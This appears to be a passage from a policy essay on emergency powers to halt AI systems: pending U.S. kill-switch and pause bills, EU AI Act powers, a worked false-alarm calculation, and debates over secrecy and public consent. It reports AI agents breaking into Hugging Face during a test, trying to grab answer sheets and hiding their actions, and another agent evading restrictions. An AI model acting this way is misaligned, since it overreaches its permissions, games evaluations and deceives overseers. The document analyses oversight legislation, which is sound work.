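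Ownership of the discussion software is a bigger problem when the subject is AI itself. A few AI companies and civic technology firms control most of the tools, so citizens might use a company's software to discuss whether the government should be able to shut down that company's systems. Even if the company did nothing dishonest, a model trained to sound balanced could give both sides equal space in its summary and make a 90 to 10 vote for a shutdown power look close. Public agencies could reduce the risk by using openly published software, having people read a sample of the comments, and printing the vote counts beside every summary.

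## Which emergency powers over AI are lawmakers asking for in advance?

Members of the U.S. Congress were drafting laws that would let officials order an AI system stopped, while European citizens' panels were discussing warning systems and preparedness education. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, members of the House introduced two bills that would give a cabinet secretary emergency powers over AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning the most advanced systems. The European Commission already has powers of this kind and could start using them in August 2026.

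| | Trigger | Decider | Permitted action | Check | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A serious incident has happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Limit or shut down the system | Petition, then a federal appeals court; report to Congress | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Hearing, then courts; Congress told within three days | Orders last 45 days, then 90, renewable; none for the power |
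| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Passage of the law | Congress, then a new regulator | Pause advanced development; ban superintelligence | A later Congress | The pause ends when the regulator has rules; the ban is permanent |
| EU AI Act | A company breaks its duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern | European Commission | Demand fixes; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | EU courts | None |

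### A switch that waits for an incident

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers companies that offer customers AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that took in at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that one of four things had happened:

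- a system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system did something its makers did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the damage reached $100 million
- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last item could cover a lot. A shopping assistant that kept ordering goods after its user told it to stop would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but she would initially decide what was proportionate.

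According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the sponsors' press release describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But the bill's four triggers are all in the past tense, so the ability to cause harm is not enough. If a company found that its new system could break into most banks, the Secretary could not order anything until the system misbehaved, so the bill offers little help with an AI capability jump. The controls it lists also apply only to systems that are already running. The list isn't exhaustive, but a judge who applied the major questions doctrine might not accept a halt to training that Congress never mentioned.

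A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. She would have five days to answer, and if she did not, the petition would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the meantime it would have to obey the order or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to approve the order.

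The bill sets no expiry date for the orders or the power, whereas Fossum and Lord found limits of 10 to 90 days in European commitments. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A minimalist would answer that any emergency power goes to whoever won the last election. But an open-ended order can outlast the official who issued it, and her successor would not have to justify keeping it.

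### The breach the bill might miss

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in light of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Yet the bill might not have let the Secretary act on that breach, because it counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) PYMNTS reports that OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one not yet released. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* describes the attack as an attempt to get the test's answer sheets.

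OpenAI could therefore argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that nobody had made Hugging Face's computers part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could side with either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing, which would clearly have been a covered incident outside a test.

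Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable because companies provoke bad behavior in tests so that they can find and fix it, and they would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. The invented AI Training Suspension Act is instead triggered by a failed test, but an outside institute does the testing. Lieu and Moran could keep their exclusion but end it when a system enters any computer outside the test without the owner's permission.

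The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the gap. The breach seems to have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill more than how they worded it.

The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to others. OpenAI does, and its unreleased model would probably count too, because the bill defines the technology by what it cost to build. But a company that kept all its best systems for its own research would not be covered. That is a serious omission if Chan and colleagues are right to worry about AI systems taking over AI research, which would happen inside companies. The Secretary could fix this, since the bill directs her to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. She could not redefine an incident, however, so only Congress could change the rule about testing.

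### Acting on a forecast

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on the same day. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

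This trigger would suit a capability jump much better, because nothing needs to have gone wrong yet and the power covers training. It also creates the problem that Slate described, in which a successful intervention leaves no evidence that it was necessary. The bill responds with a sequence of deadlines:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. She must first give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless she explains in writing why there is no time.
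2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. She has 30 days to decide the outcome.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, she must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
4. She may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

If the company waited until the tenth day to apply and the Secretary took the full 30 days, she would have five days left to issue a final order. A halt could last 135 days on a single set of written findings, and three renewals would extend it past a year. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days but would never have to vote. Under the invented Act, by contrast, an order lapses after 30 days unless parliament extends it.

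No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of work because of a preliminary judgment that no judge had reviewed. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. She would have to publish redacted final orders, but not provisional ones, so a halt could begin and end without anyone seeing the reasons except the company, some officials and a few congressional committees.

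The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government. If the assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This resembles the separation between the invented institute and the minister, except that, unlike the assessor, the institute doesn't depend on the companies for its income. The bill requires yearly reports to Congress on how independent the assessors are. It also asks the assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On Pitkin's account, representatives should consult the public on such questions of value.

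Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would count. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position, could raise that threshold but not lower it. If researchers found a way to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill addresses a problem seen with past emergency powers, that officials who find one law too strict may use another. It would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The words "on the ground" may let officials avoid the bill by giving a different reason. For example, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, it could have said that it was keeping a sensitive technology from foreigners, without mentioning a catastrophe. Presidents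 may also claim powers under the Constitution, which a statute can limit only in part.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's office says it is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Voters in those states would lose some of what their legislators passed, in return for a federal power that most of them have probably never heard of.

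### A pause with no trigger

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want Congress to act without waiting for an emergency. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, a temporary pause on advanced AI development, and efforts to reach international agreements that would stop other countries from building what the United States had banned. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, adds that a new cabinet-level agency would regulate advanced AI. The pause would end once the regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

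This bill is hardly a contingency plan, because the law itself would start the pause. Nobody would have to decide whether an emergency had begun, and people would know from the day the law passed what it stopped. A German court might prefer it to the other two bills, since the legislature would settle the essential question itself.

The definitions would still leave the regulator a lot to decide. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A lawyer could argue that some systems already on sale meet the first test. If they do, a ban that most people would think covers future machines might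 also cover the software that the charity's director uses to look for antibiotics.

### What the European Commission can already do

The EU's AI Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model when it suspects a breach or wants to investigate a risk, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about risk across the EU, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

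These powers mainly cover models on the European market. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission couldn't use it to halt a training run in California, or even one in France. If a model's capabilities jumped inside a laboratory, the Commission would have no clear power to act until the company released a model.

Europe's law received far more scrutiny than any of the American bills. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. But the original proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled much of those rules in closed meetings in late 2023. A European who followed the debate about face recognition in public places would have had little reason to notice the power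 to recall a model.

### One senator's objection

The simplest of these proposals is the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and the companies, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The procedure suits uncontroversial business, but a senator can also use it to make a colleague object in public.

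The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to the bill. Kennedy warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might, in the worst case, escape human control, and he wanted to balance innovation with public safety. Paul answered that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He said AI would soon be everywhere in the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions.

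Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only add delay. Kennedy admitted that his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports.

Outside the chamber, Kennedy said that his party's senators had no appetite for doing anything about AI, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a Fox News report. Paul told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate how regulation should work.

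A trustee theorist would make the same complaint as Paul. If nobody had objected, the Senate would have approved a rule for an entire industry without a committee examining the text, although the House would still have had to pass it. His example about doctors is also a fair criticism of a bill that covers "advanced" models without a clear limit. Drafters can set one, as Lieu and Moran did with their thresholds of $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue.

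Kennedy also had evidence for his complaint. WFMD reports that the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had met lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to sketch a plan for AI, and that Congress had passed no limits on its development since. A study also takes time, and the delay might do little harm at today's pace of progress but a great deal during the kind of acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

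Neither senator's remedy involved the public. Paul wanted legislators to learn more, mainly from people whose companies the law would restrain. Downs predicted this imbalance. Kennedy's bill raises fewer questions of consent than the others because it gives officials no power to stop anything. It would make a shutdown possible but leave the decision to a company's managers, whom voters cannot remove.

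### Where the bills stood in December

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass his bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By October 5, at least eleven representatives had cosponsored it, nine of them Democrats, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk (2026). The bill was still pending in late November.

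In early September the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Stanciuc reported in mid-September that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's ban or a separate safety bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the Congress that voters elected in November, which would give them a chance to close the gaps in their drafts and tell the public more clearly what they are asking for.

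### What emergency planners write about

Drafters who want to improve these bills can draw on a small body of research about AI emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, covers how governments would detect a system that had escaped human control, who would pass on the warning, and how governments could contain the system.

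In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, say that definitions of loss of control vary widely and propose three grades based on an incident's severity and duration. A scale like this would help with the AI Kill Switch Act, where one definition could cover both a disobedient shopping assistant and a system that had taken over a power grid. Stix and colleagues also recommend limiting in advance where companies deploy AI systems, what tools the systems can use and what permissions they have.

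*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, 2025) considers what governments would need before they could carry out a coordinated halt. For example, officials can't enforce an order to stop training if they don't know where the necessary chips are. None of the American bills would set up a system for tracking the chips.

Chinese authorities organize emergency management in four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery) and are extending this framework to AI. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), James Zhang and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety policies that many Western AI companies have published. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them and decide in advance what precautions each level of danger requires. Zhang and colleagues think this would supply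 much of what the prevention and warning phases still lack.

These researchers pay little attention to public consent. They ask who will notice a danger and what will stop it, and they treat ordinary people mostly as those who need protection. Chan and colleagues come closer when they warn that a government could use a badly drafted power to favor one company, but they are worried about abuse, not about whether the public agreed to the power. This is understandable, because these researchers are writing for governments that often have no plan at all. In China, voters can't remove the government, so it lacks even the authority that minimalists derive from elections.

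Still, because of this omission, a government that based its plan on this literature would get advice on detection and containment, but much less on how many lost jobs or delayed medicines a given reduction in risk would justify. Officials might then treat setting the trigger as a purely technical matter, which Fossum and Lord call emergency technocracy.

### Pauses nobody voted for

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026 without any of these laws in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several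 weeks. In September, after another incident in which an agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause most other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident it had added enough safeguards.

The deliberative argument from coercion doesn't apply to these pauses, because a company that stops its own work coerces nobody. The charity's director might see no difference, since she would wait just as long for the next system and the company would owe her even less of an explanation than the minister did. The pauses also show that a halt is technically possible, at least for a few weeks inside one company.

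But the company decides what counts as a trigger, how long the pause lasts and whether its new safeguards are good enough. It can also abandon a promise to pause. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, then weakened that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its customers had no vote on the change, which was public.

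## Which standard should a plan for a sudden AI capability jump meet?

If a system failed the institute's test, the technology minister would not know for certain that it was dangerous, because any test gives false alarms. The invented Act leaves her to decide whether the alarm is reason enough to stop an industry for a month, which depends partly on facts and partly on values.

### What an alarm is worth

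The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the institute tests the most capable systems every month, and a real emergency occurs in 1% of months. The test catches 90% of the real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5% of the harmless months. In 10,000 months, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No emergency | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

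Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, about 15%. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless months are so much more common that most alarms come from them.

Let D be the loss from suspending training when there was no danger, and L the extra loss from failing to suspend when the danger was real. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, the average loss is (1 − p) × D from suspending and p × L from waiting. The minister should suspend when p × L is larger, that is, when p exceeds D/(D + L).

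If L is 10 and D is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so a 15% alarm justifies a suspension. If D is 3, the threshold is 3/13, or about 23%, and the minister should wait. Two ministers who agree about the test and the danger could therefore make opposite decisions if they assign different values to D.

Ministers can express the same disagreement without algebra. In this example, there are about five and a half false alarms for every real one. A minister who sets D at 1 would accept up to ten needless suspensions to prevent one disaster, while one who sets it at 3 would accept only three. Most people could discuss how many needless suspensions they would accept, even if they could not check the test.

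Experts should supply the facts, and better facts can sometimes settle the disagreement. Suppose the institute repeats the test after an alarm, and its errors the second time are unrelated to its errors the first time. About 81 of the 90 dangerous systems would fail again, but only about 25 of the 495 harmless ones would. A second failure would raise the probability of real danger to 77%, and both ministers would suspend. If the system passed, the probability would fall to about 2%, and neither would suspend. However, a flaw in the test could mislead the institute twice, and a dangerous system might cause harm before the second test.

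The 1% is also much less certain than it looks, because no country has been through an AI capability jump and nobody can count how often a failed test has meant disaster. If real emergencies were half as common, an alarm would be real about 8% of the time and neither minister should act on it. If they were twice as common, an alarm would be real about 27% of the time and both ministers should act.

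Economists can estimate how much income a month without training would cost, but they can't look up how many months of delay to antibiotics research are worth accepting to avoid a small chance of thousands of deaths. Whoever writes the trigger for suspending training makes that judgment, possibly without noticing. A limit of one successful attempt in ten would catch more dangerous systems than a limit of three in ten, but it would also stop more harmless ones, so members of parliament who accept either number are choosing how many needless suspensions to tolerate.

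Minimalists would leave this choice to whoever won the election. Trustee theorists would leave it to representatives who had asked how many false alarms to expect. Pitkin's rule that representatives should consult the public more on questions of value moves trustee theorists somewhat closer to deliberative theorists, who want citizens to weigh the choice themselves.

### Speed, permanence and changing facts

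Defenders of electoral delegation are right that the public cannot debate a plan on the day of a failed test, and even a few weeks of discussion could be too slow during the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. But parliament passes the Act long before any test, and that is when Scarry wanted a country to deliberate.

A short delay can also do little harm. If a needless month-long suspension does harm of 3, a needless three-day one might do about 0.3. With L still at 10, the threshold would fall to about 3%, so both ministers would stop training for three days while the institute repeated its test. They could then decide about a full month with better evidence. This works only if stopping training for three days would contain the danger, which it would not if a copy of the system were already running elsewhere.

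Nobody can be sure of recalling a system that has spread to thousands of computers, but the minister can lift a mistaken suspension, and a company can usually survive a lost month. Destruction is permanent, which is a good reason to grant a power to suspend more readily than a power to destroy.

But needless suspensions would add up. With monthly tests and a 5% rate of false alarms, a minister who acted on every alarm would order about three needless suspensions during the Act's five years. The chance of at least one real emergency in that time would be a little under one in two. Legislators considering renewal should expect this record, because otherwise a law that was working as designed could look like a failure. Citizens should hear about it before the law passes, for the same reason.

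The technical difficulty of the subject is a reason not to ask the public to judge the test. After a day of discussion in the 2006 flu meetings, most participants still didn't know how many people might fall ill. But that difficulty is a much weaker reason not to ask the public how much to give up for safety, who should have the power, or how long it should last.

Plans also become outdated. A public that approved a trigger in 2027 would have had that year's systems in mind, and a mini-public can't reconvene for every new model. Parliament could put the parts that change slowly (the decider, the permitted action, the tolerated number of false alarms, the end date) in the Act and let the institute update the test. German courts accepted a similar division for nuclear reactors. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic body's decision could bind for a fixed period, such as two years,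 or until a stated event, such as a model passing a particular test. A mini-public's answer about false alarms could likewise expire once the systems had changed too much.

The calculation can include the risk of abuse. Suppose an honest but needless suspension does 1 unit of damage, and one needless suspension in ten is really a favor to a rival company and does 10. The average damage rises to 1.9, and the threshold for suspending rises from 9% to 16%, just above the 15% chance that the alarm is real. A country that doesn't trust its minister should wait for stronger evidence than one that does. Open rules and outside checks make abuse less likely, so they can justify acting sooner. Supporters of strong emergency powers rarely mention this advantage of public scrutiny.

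### People who cannot vote on the plan

The calculation also depends on whose losses the minister counts. Suppose a needless suspension does 2 units of harm at home and 1 abroad, while a dangerous system left running does 10 at home and 30 abroad. If she counts only her own country, she should suspend when the chance of danger is above 2/12, or 17%, so a 15% chance is too low. If she counts everyone, the threshold falls to 3/43, or 7%, and she should suspend at 15%. With other numbers, counting everyone could raise the threshold, for example if foreign hospitals would lose more from a delayed medicine than her own country would.

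Fossum and Lord write that democracies' responses to modern emergencies are no longer just their own affair. They cite the legal scholar Christian Joerges, who considers it a constitutional defect that democratic states do not represent the outsiders their decisions affect. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic is a clear case, since it was aimed at foreign nationals, who could not vote in American elections.

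None of the three views deals well with people who are affected by the plan but can't vote. Foreigners can't remove the minister, so the minimalist argument offers them no protection. Burke wanted members of Parliament to seek the interest of one nation. Deliberative theorists who think a government must justify itself to everyone it affects would include foreigners, but those who follow Lafont's narrower principle would mostly exclude them, because the Act does not govern them. Children can't vote the minister out either, and they would live with the results for longer than the voters.

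Parliament could at least require the institute to report failed tests to other governments. It could also publish two estimates of the costs, one for the country and one for the world, so that a minister who counted only her own citizens would have to admit it. A mini-public could hear from foreign witnesses, and Meta's 2023 forum shows that organizers can run the same discussion in several countries. But advising would give foreigners much less influence than voting.

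### What may the government keep secret?

A government can't publish every part of a plan. If the institute released the exact tasks in its test, developers could train their systems to pass them, perhaps by accident. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Thompson accepted that some democratic policies would fail if governments made them public. Yet citizens can't hold officials to account for what they don't know about. Thompson wrote that this conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself" (quoted in Rahul Sagar, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007).

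Thompson's solution resembles the view of experts he set out with Gutmann. Under it, a government may keep something secret if it has openly justified the rule that allows the secrecy, which theorists call second-order publicity. The public doesn't see the secret, but it knows what kind of thing the government is hiding and why, and can object to the rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains why this is reasonable through Kant's test, which holds that a political action is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. Police planning a surprise operation against the mafia can't announce the date, because the suspects would hide. The secrecy doesn't make the operation unjust, because the police can publicly defend the general principle that they sometimes raid suspected criminals without warning. American agencies sometimes go further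 and refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. *Publicity* argues that a rule allowing even this can pass Kant's test if the grounds for refusal have been debated in public and somebody checks how officials use them.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended the opposite position. He thought secrecy could sometimes make an action right, and that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. A government that followed him would hide both its emergency power and the rule that allowed it to do so, so nobody outside the government could object to either.

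Under the hypothetical Act, the institute could keep its current tasks and the defenses of its closed network secret. Parliament should make public that the power exists, who holds it, what kind of failure triggers it, how many false alarms are expected, and what limits apply to the minister. A committee that included opposition members could inspect the secret tasks, and the institute could release old tasks once it had replaced them.

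Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders do not meet this standard, because no public rule allowed them and Johnson denied that they existed. The presidential emergency action documents are a harder case, because the public knows that they exist. But that is not enough to meet the standard, because no public rule specifies what they may contain.

Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, rejects a more common defense of secrecy, that a government may hide whatever it must to survive or act effectively. She points out that citizens can't authorize what their government stops them from knowing. One of her examples is the American surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The program depended on judgments about how great the danger was and how much privacy to give up for security, and secrecy kept people from debating either. By the same reasoning, parliament could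 hide the institute's test but not the number of needless suspensions it was willing to accept.

Thompson remarked that citizens might well consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity". *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reads this as an appeal to hypothetical consent, which is open to Simmons's objection that people who would have accepted a plan still never authorized it. A public rule about secrecy is a stronger basis for consent because people can actually oppose it.

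Even when a rule allowing secrecy is public, officials can use it more and more widely. Britain's freedom of information law let ministers block disclosures in "exceptional circumstances". The information commissioner warned that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release cabinet minutes, as they had after the Iraq war, the exception would become the norm. Mokrosinska describes the dispute in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Secrecy at the institute might also become the norm unless someone outside the ministry reviewed what it kept secret.

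### Can today's public bind tomorrow's?

Supporters of advance planning often compare it to the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens but knew their song would drive him to his death. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. A public that expects to panic after an AI accident, or to be tempted by the profits of a dangerous system, might likewise decide in advance what its government may do.

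In Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked this way of defending constitutions. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out his objections:

- Ulysses was one man whose judgment was about to fail. A later majority that rejects an earlier decision may simply disagree, in good faith, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the people's true will.
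- Ulysses gave his crew exact orders. Judges who enforce broad principles have to interpret them, so they are using their own judgment.
- Panic passes quickly, so a rule that delays decisions would protect people from it without taking the decision away from them.

The first objection is serious for the invented Act. If voters turned against it after three needless suspensions, they might have learned something that the people who passed it did not know. The second objection is weaker. The Act's limit of three attempts in ten is close to an exact order, although the minister still chooses whether to act. A trigger such as "serious risk to public safety" would leave much more to interpretation.

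Kis accepts the differences between Ulysses and a nation but thinks Waldron draws the wrong conclusion. He argues that the same objections would rule out elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. Representatives are a tiny part of the public, they do not take exact orders from it, and many voters disagree with them. Kis thinks reasonable people can bind themselves without expecting to go mad, if one way of deciding is more likely than another to reach good decisions. He builds on Stephen Holmes's defense of constitutions in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. According to Kis, Holmes's main point is that a group can't act together until it has settled how it will decide.

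Kis's argument supports the parts of the Act that fix a procedure. A legislature that has heard from engineers and critics is probably better placed to decide what a minister may do than one that votes the day after a frightening accident. But later voters may understand AI much better than earlier ones did, in which case the argument supports letting them decide. An ordinary majority should therefore be able to repeal the Act at any time. Waldron's idea of a delay would work well here, since a two-week wait before repeal would do little harm and would give a panicked or heavily lobbied parliament time to think, though the same wait before every suspension could do a great deal of harm.

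Even an enthusiastic public vote can't make every power acceptable. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) answers another of Waldron's criticisms, that the people could vote for an undemocratic policy without making it democratic. González-Ricoy thinks constitutional rights can survive this criticism. A law that let the minister suspend training forever, with no appeal, could not survive it, however many people had studied the law.

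A careful law does not guarantee that a later government will obey it. Mokrosinska describes a problem that the legal scholar Mark Tushnet raised. Even if a law lists every emergency that would justify suspending the normal rules, a government facing an unlisted emergency can claim that it justifies suspending the list too. For example, a minister might suspend training of a system that had passed every test but turned out to be able to persuade its operators to switch off their safeguards.

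Mokrosinska uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an action and vindicating it. Officials justify an action with reasons they could give beforehand, while the public vindicates it by later finding, all things considered, no reason to regret it, even though it broke the rules. The minister could break the law openly and ask parliament to forgive her. But forgiveness would be hard to get if Slate is right that people can't see the danger once it has been prevented. Parliament could partly avoid this problem by adding a second, much weaker power for dangers that the test doesn't measure, such as a three-day hold that the institute's director must also sign.

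### "Strong public buy-in"

Campaigners against superintelligence have demanded public consent more directly than most politicians have. In October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organized the statement and recorded more than 15,000 signatures on the first day (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

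*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of the proposed ban, which would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions match the two parts of the minister's decision. Scientists would judge how likely a disaster was, and the public would judge whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

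The statement doesn't define buy-in. A favorable opinion poll would measure perceived legitimacy, but it wouldn't show that people had weighed the arguments. A deliberative theorist would want a mini-public or a long national debate. A minimalist could say that a party that won an election after promising to lift the ban had enough buy-in.

The organizers' own poll shows how easily campaigners can stretch a result. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who rejected the current lack of regulation, or had no opinion about it, may have wanted anything from stricter testing to a ban.

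If the public paid no attention, the statement's ban would continue, because only strong support could lift it, whereas under the invented Act training would continue and the minister would be free to stop it. People who think that superintelligence could kill everyone will prefer the ban, since they set L extremely high. But a long ban would also be a drastic response, and the signatories ask for public buy-in only before it ends, so the charity's director could fairly ask for a say before it began.

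### Making a suspension harder to extend

So far the argument has mostly concerned consent before an emergency. Ackerman (2004) proposed a way to test consent while an emergency continues. Writing about terrorism, he worried that each attack would lead governments to restrict freedom permanently, and he wanted emergency powers that would help for a short time and then end.

Under his plan, the president or prime minister could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks at most if it was not. After that the emergency would end unless legislators renewed it, and every renewal would need a larger majority. For a parliament with 400 members, it would work like this:

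| Vote | Share needed | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| First vote, within two weeks | More than half | 201 |
| Two months later | 60% | 240 |
| Four months later | 70% | 280 |
| Six months later, and every two months after that | 80% | 320 |

Ackerman gives several reasons for this "supermajoritarian escalator". Repeated votes force politicians and the press to ask again whether the emergency is still necessary. If the emergency depends on opposition votes, the governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's only savior. Ministers who know they will need those votes have a reason to use their powers gently. And a legislator who has already supported the emergency twice can vote against it without looking weak. By contrast, when Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its founding, and its parliament could renew it each year by a simple majority.

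Votes mean little if legislators don't know what is happening. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition the chairs and most of the seats on the oversight committees. The government would have to show the committees every document immediately, and they would report to the other legislators before each renewal, in secret session if necessary. Legislators could then tell the public the main points. He writes that an emergency should not last for months "without the informed consent of the broader public", but he relies on opposition leaders to obtain it. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish a report.

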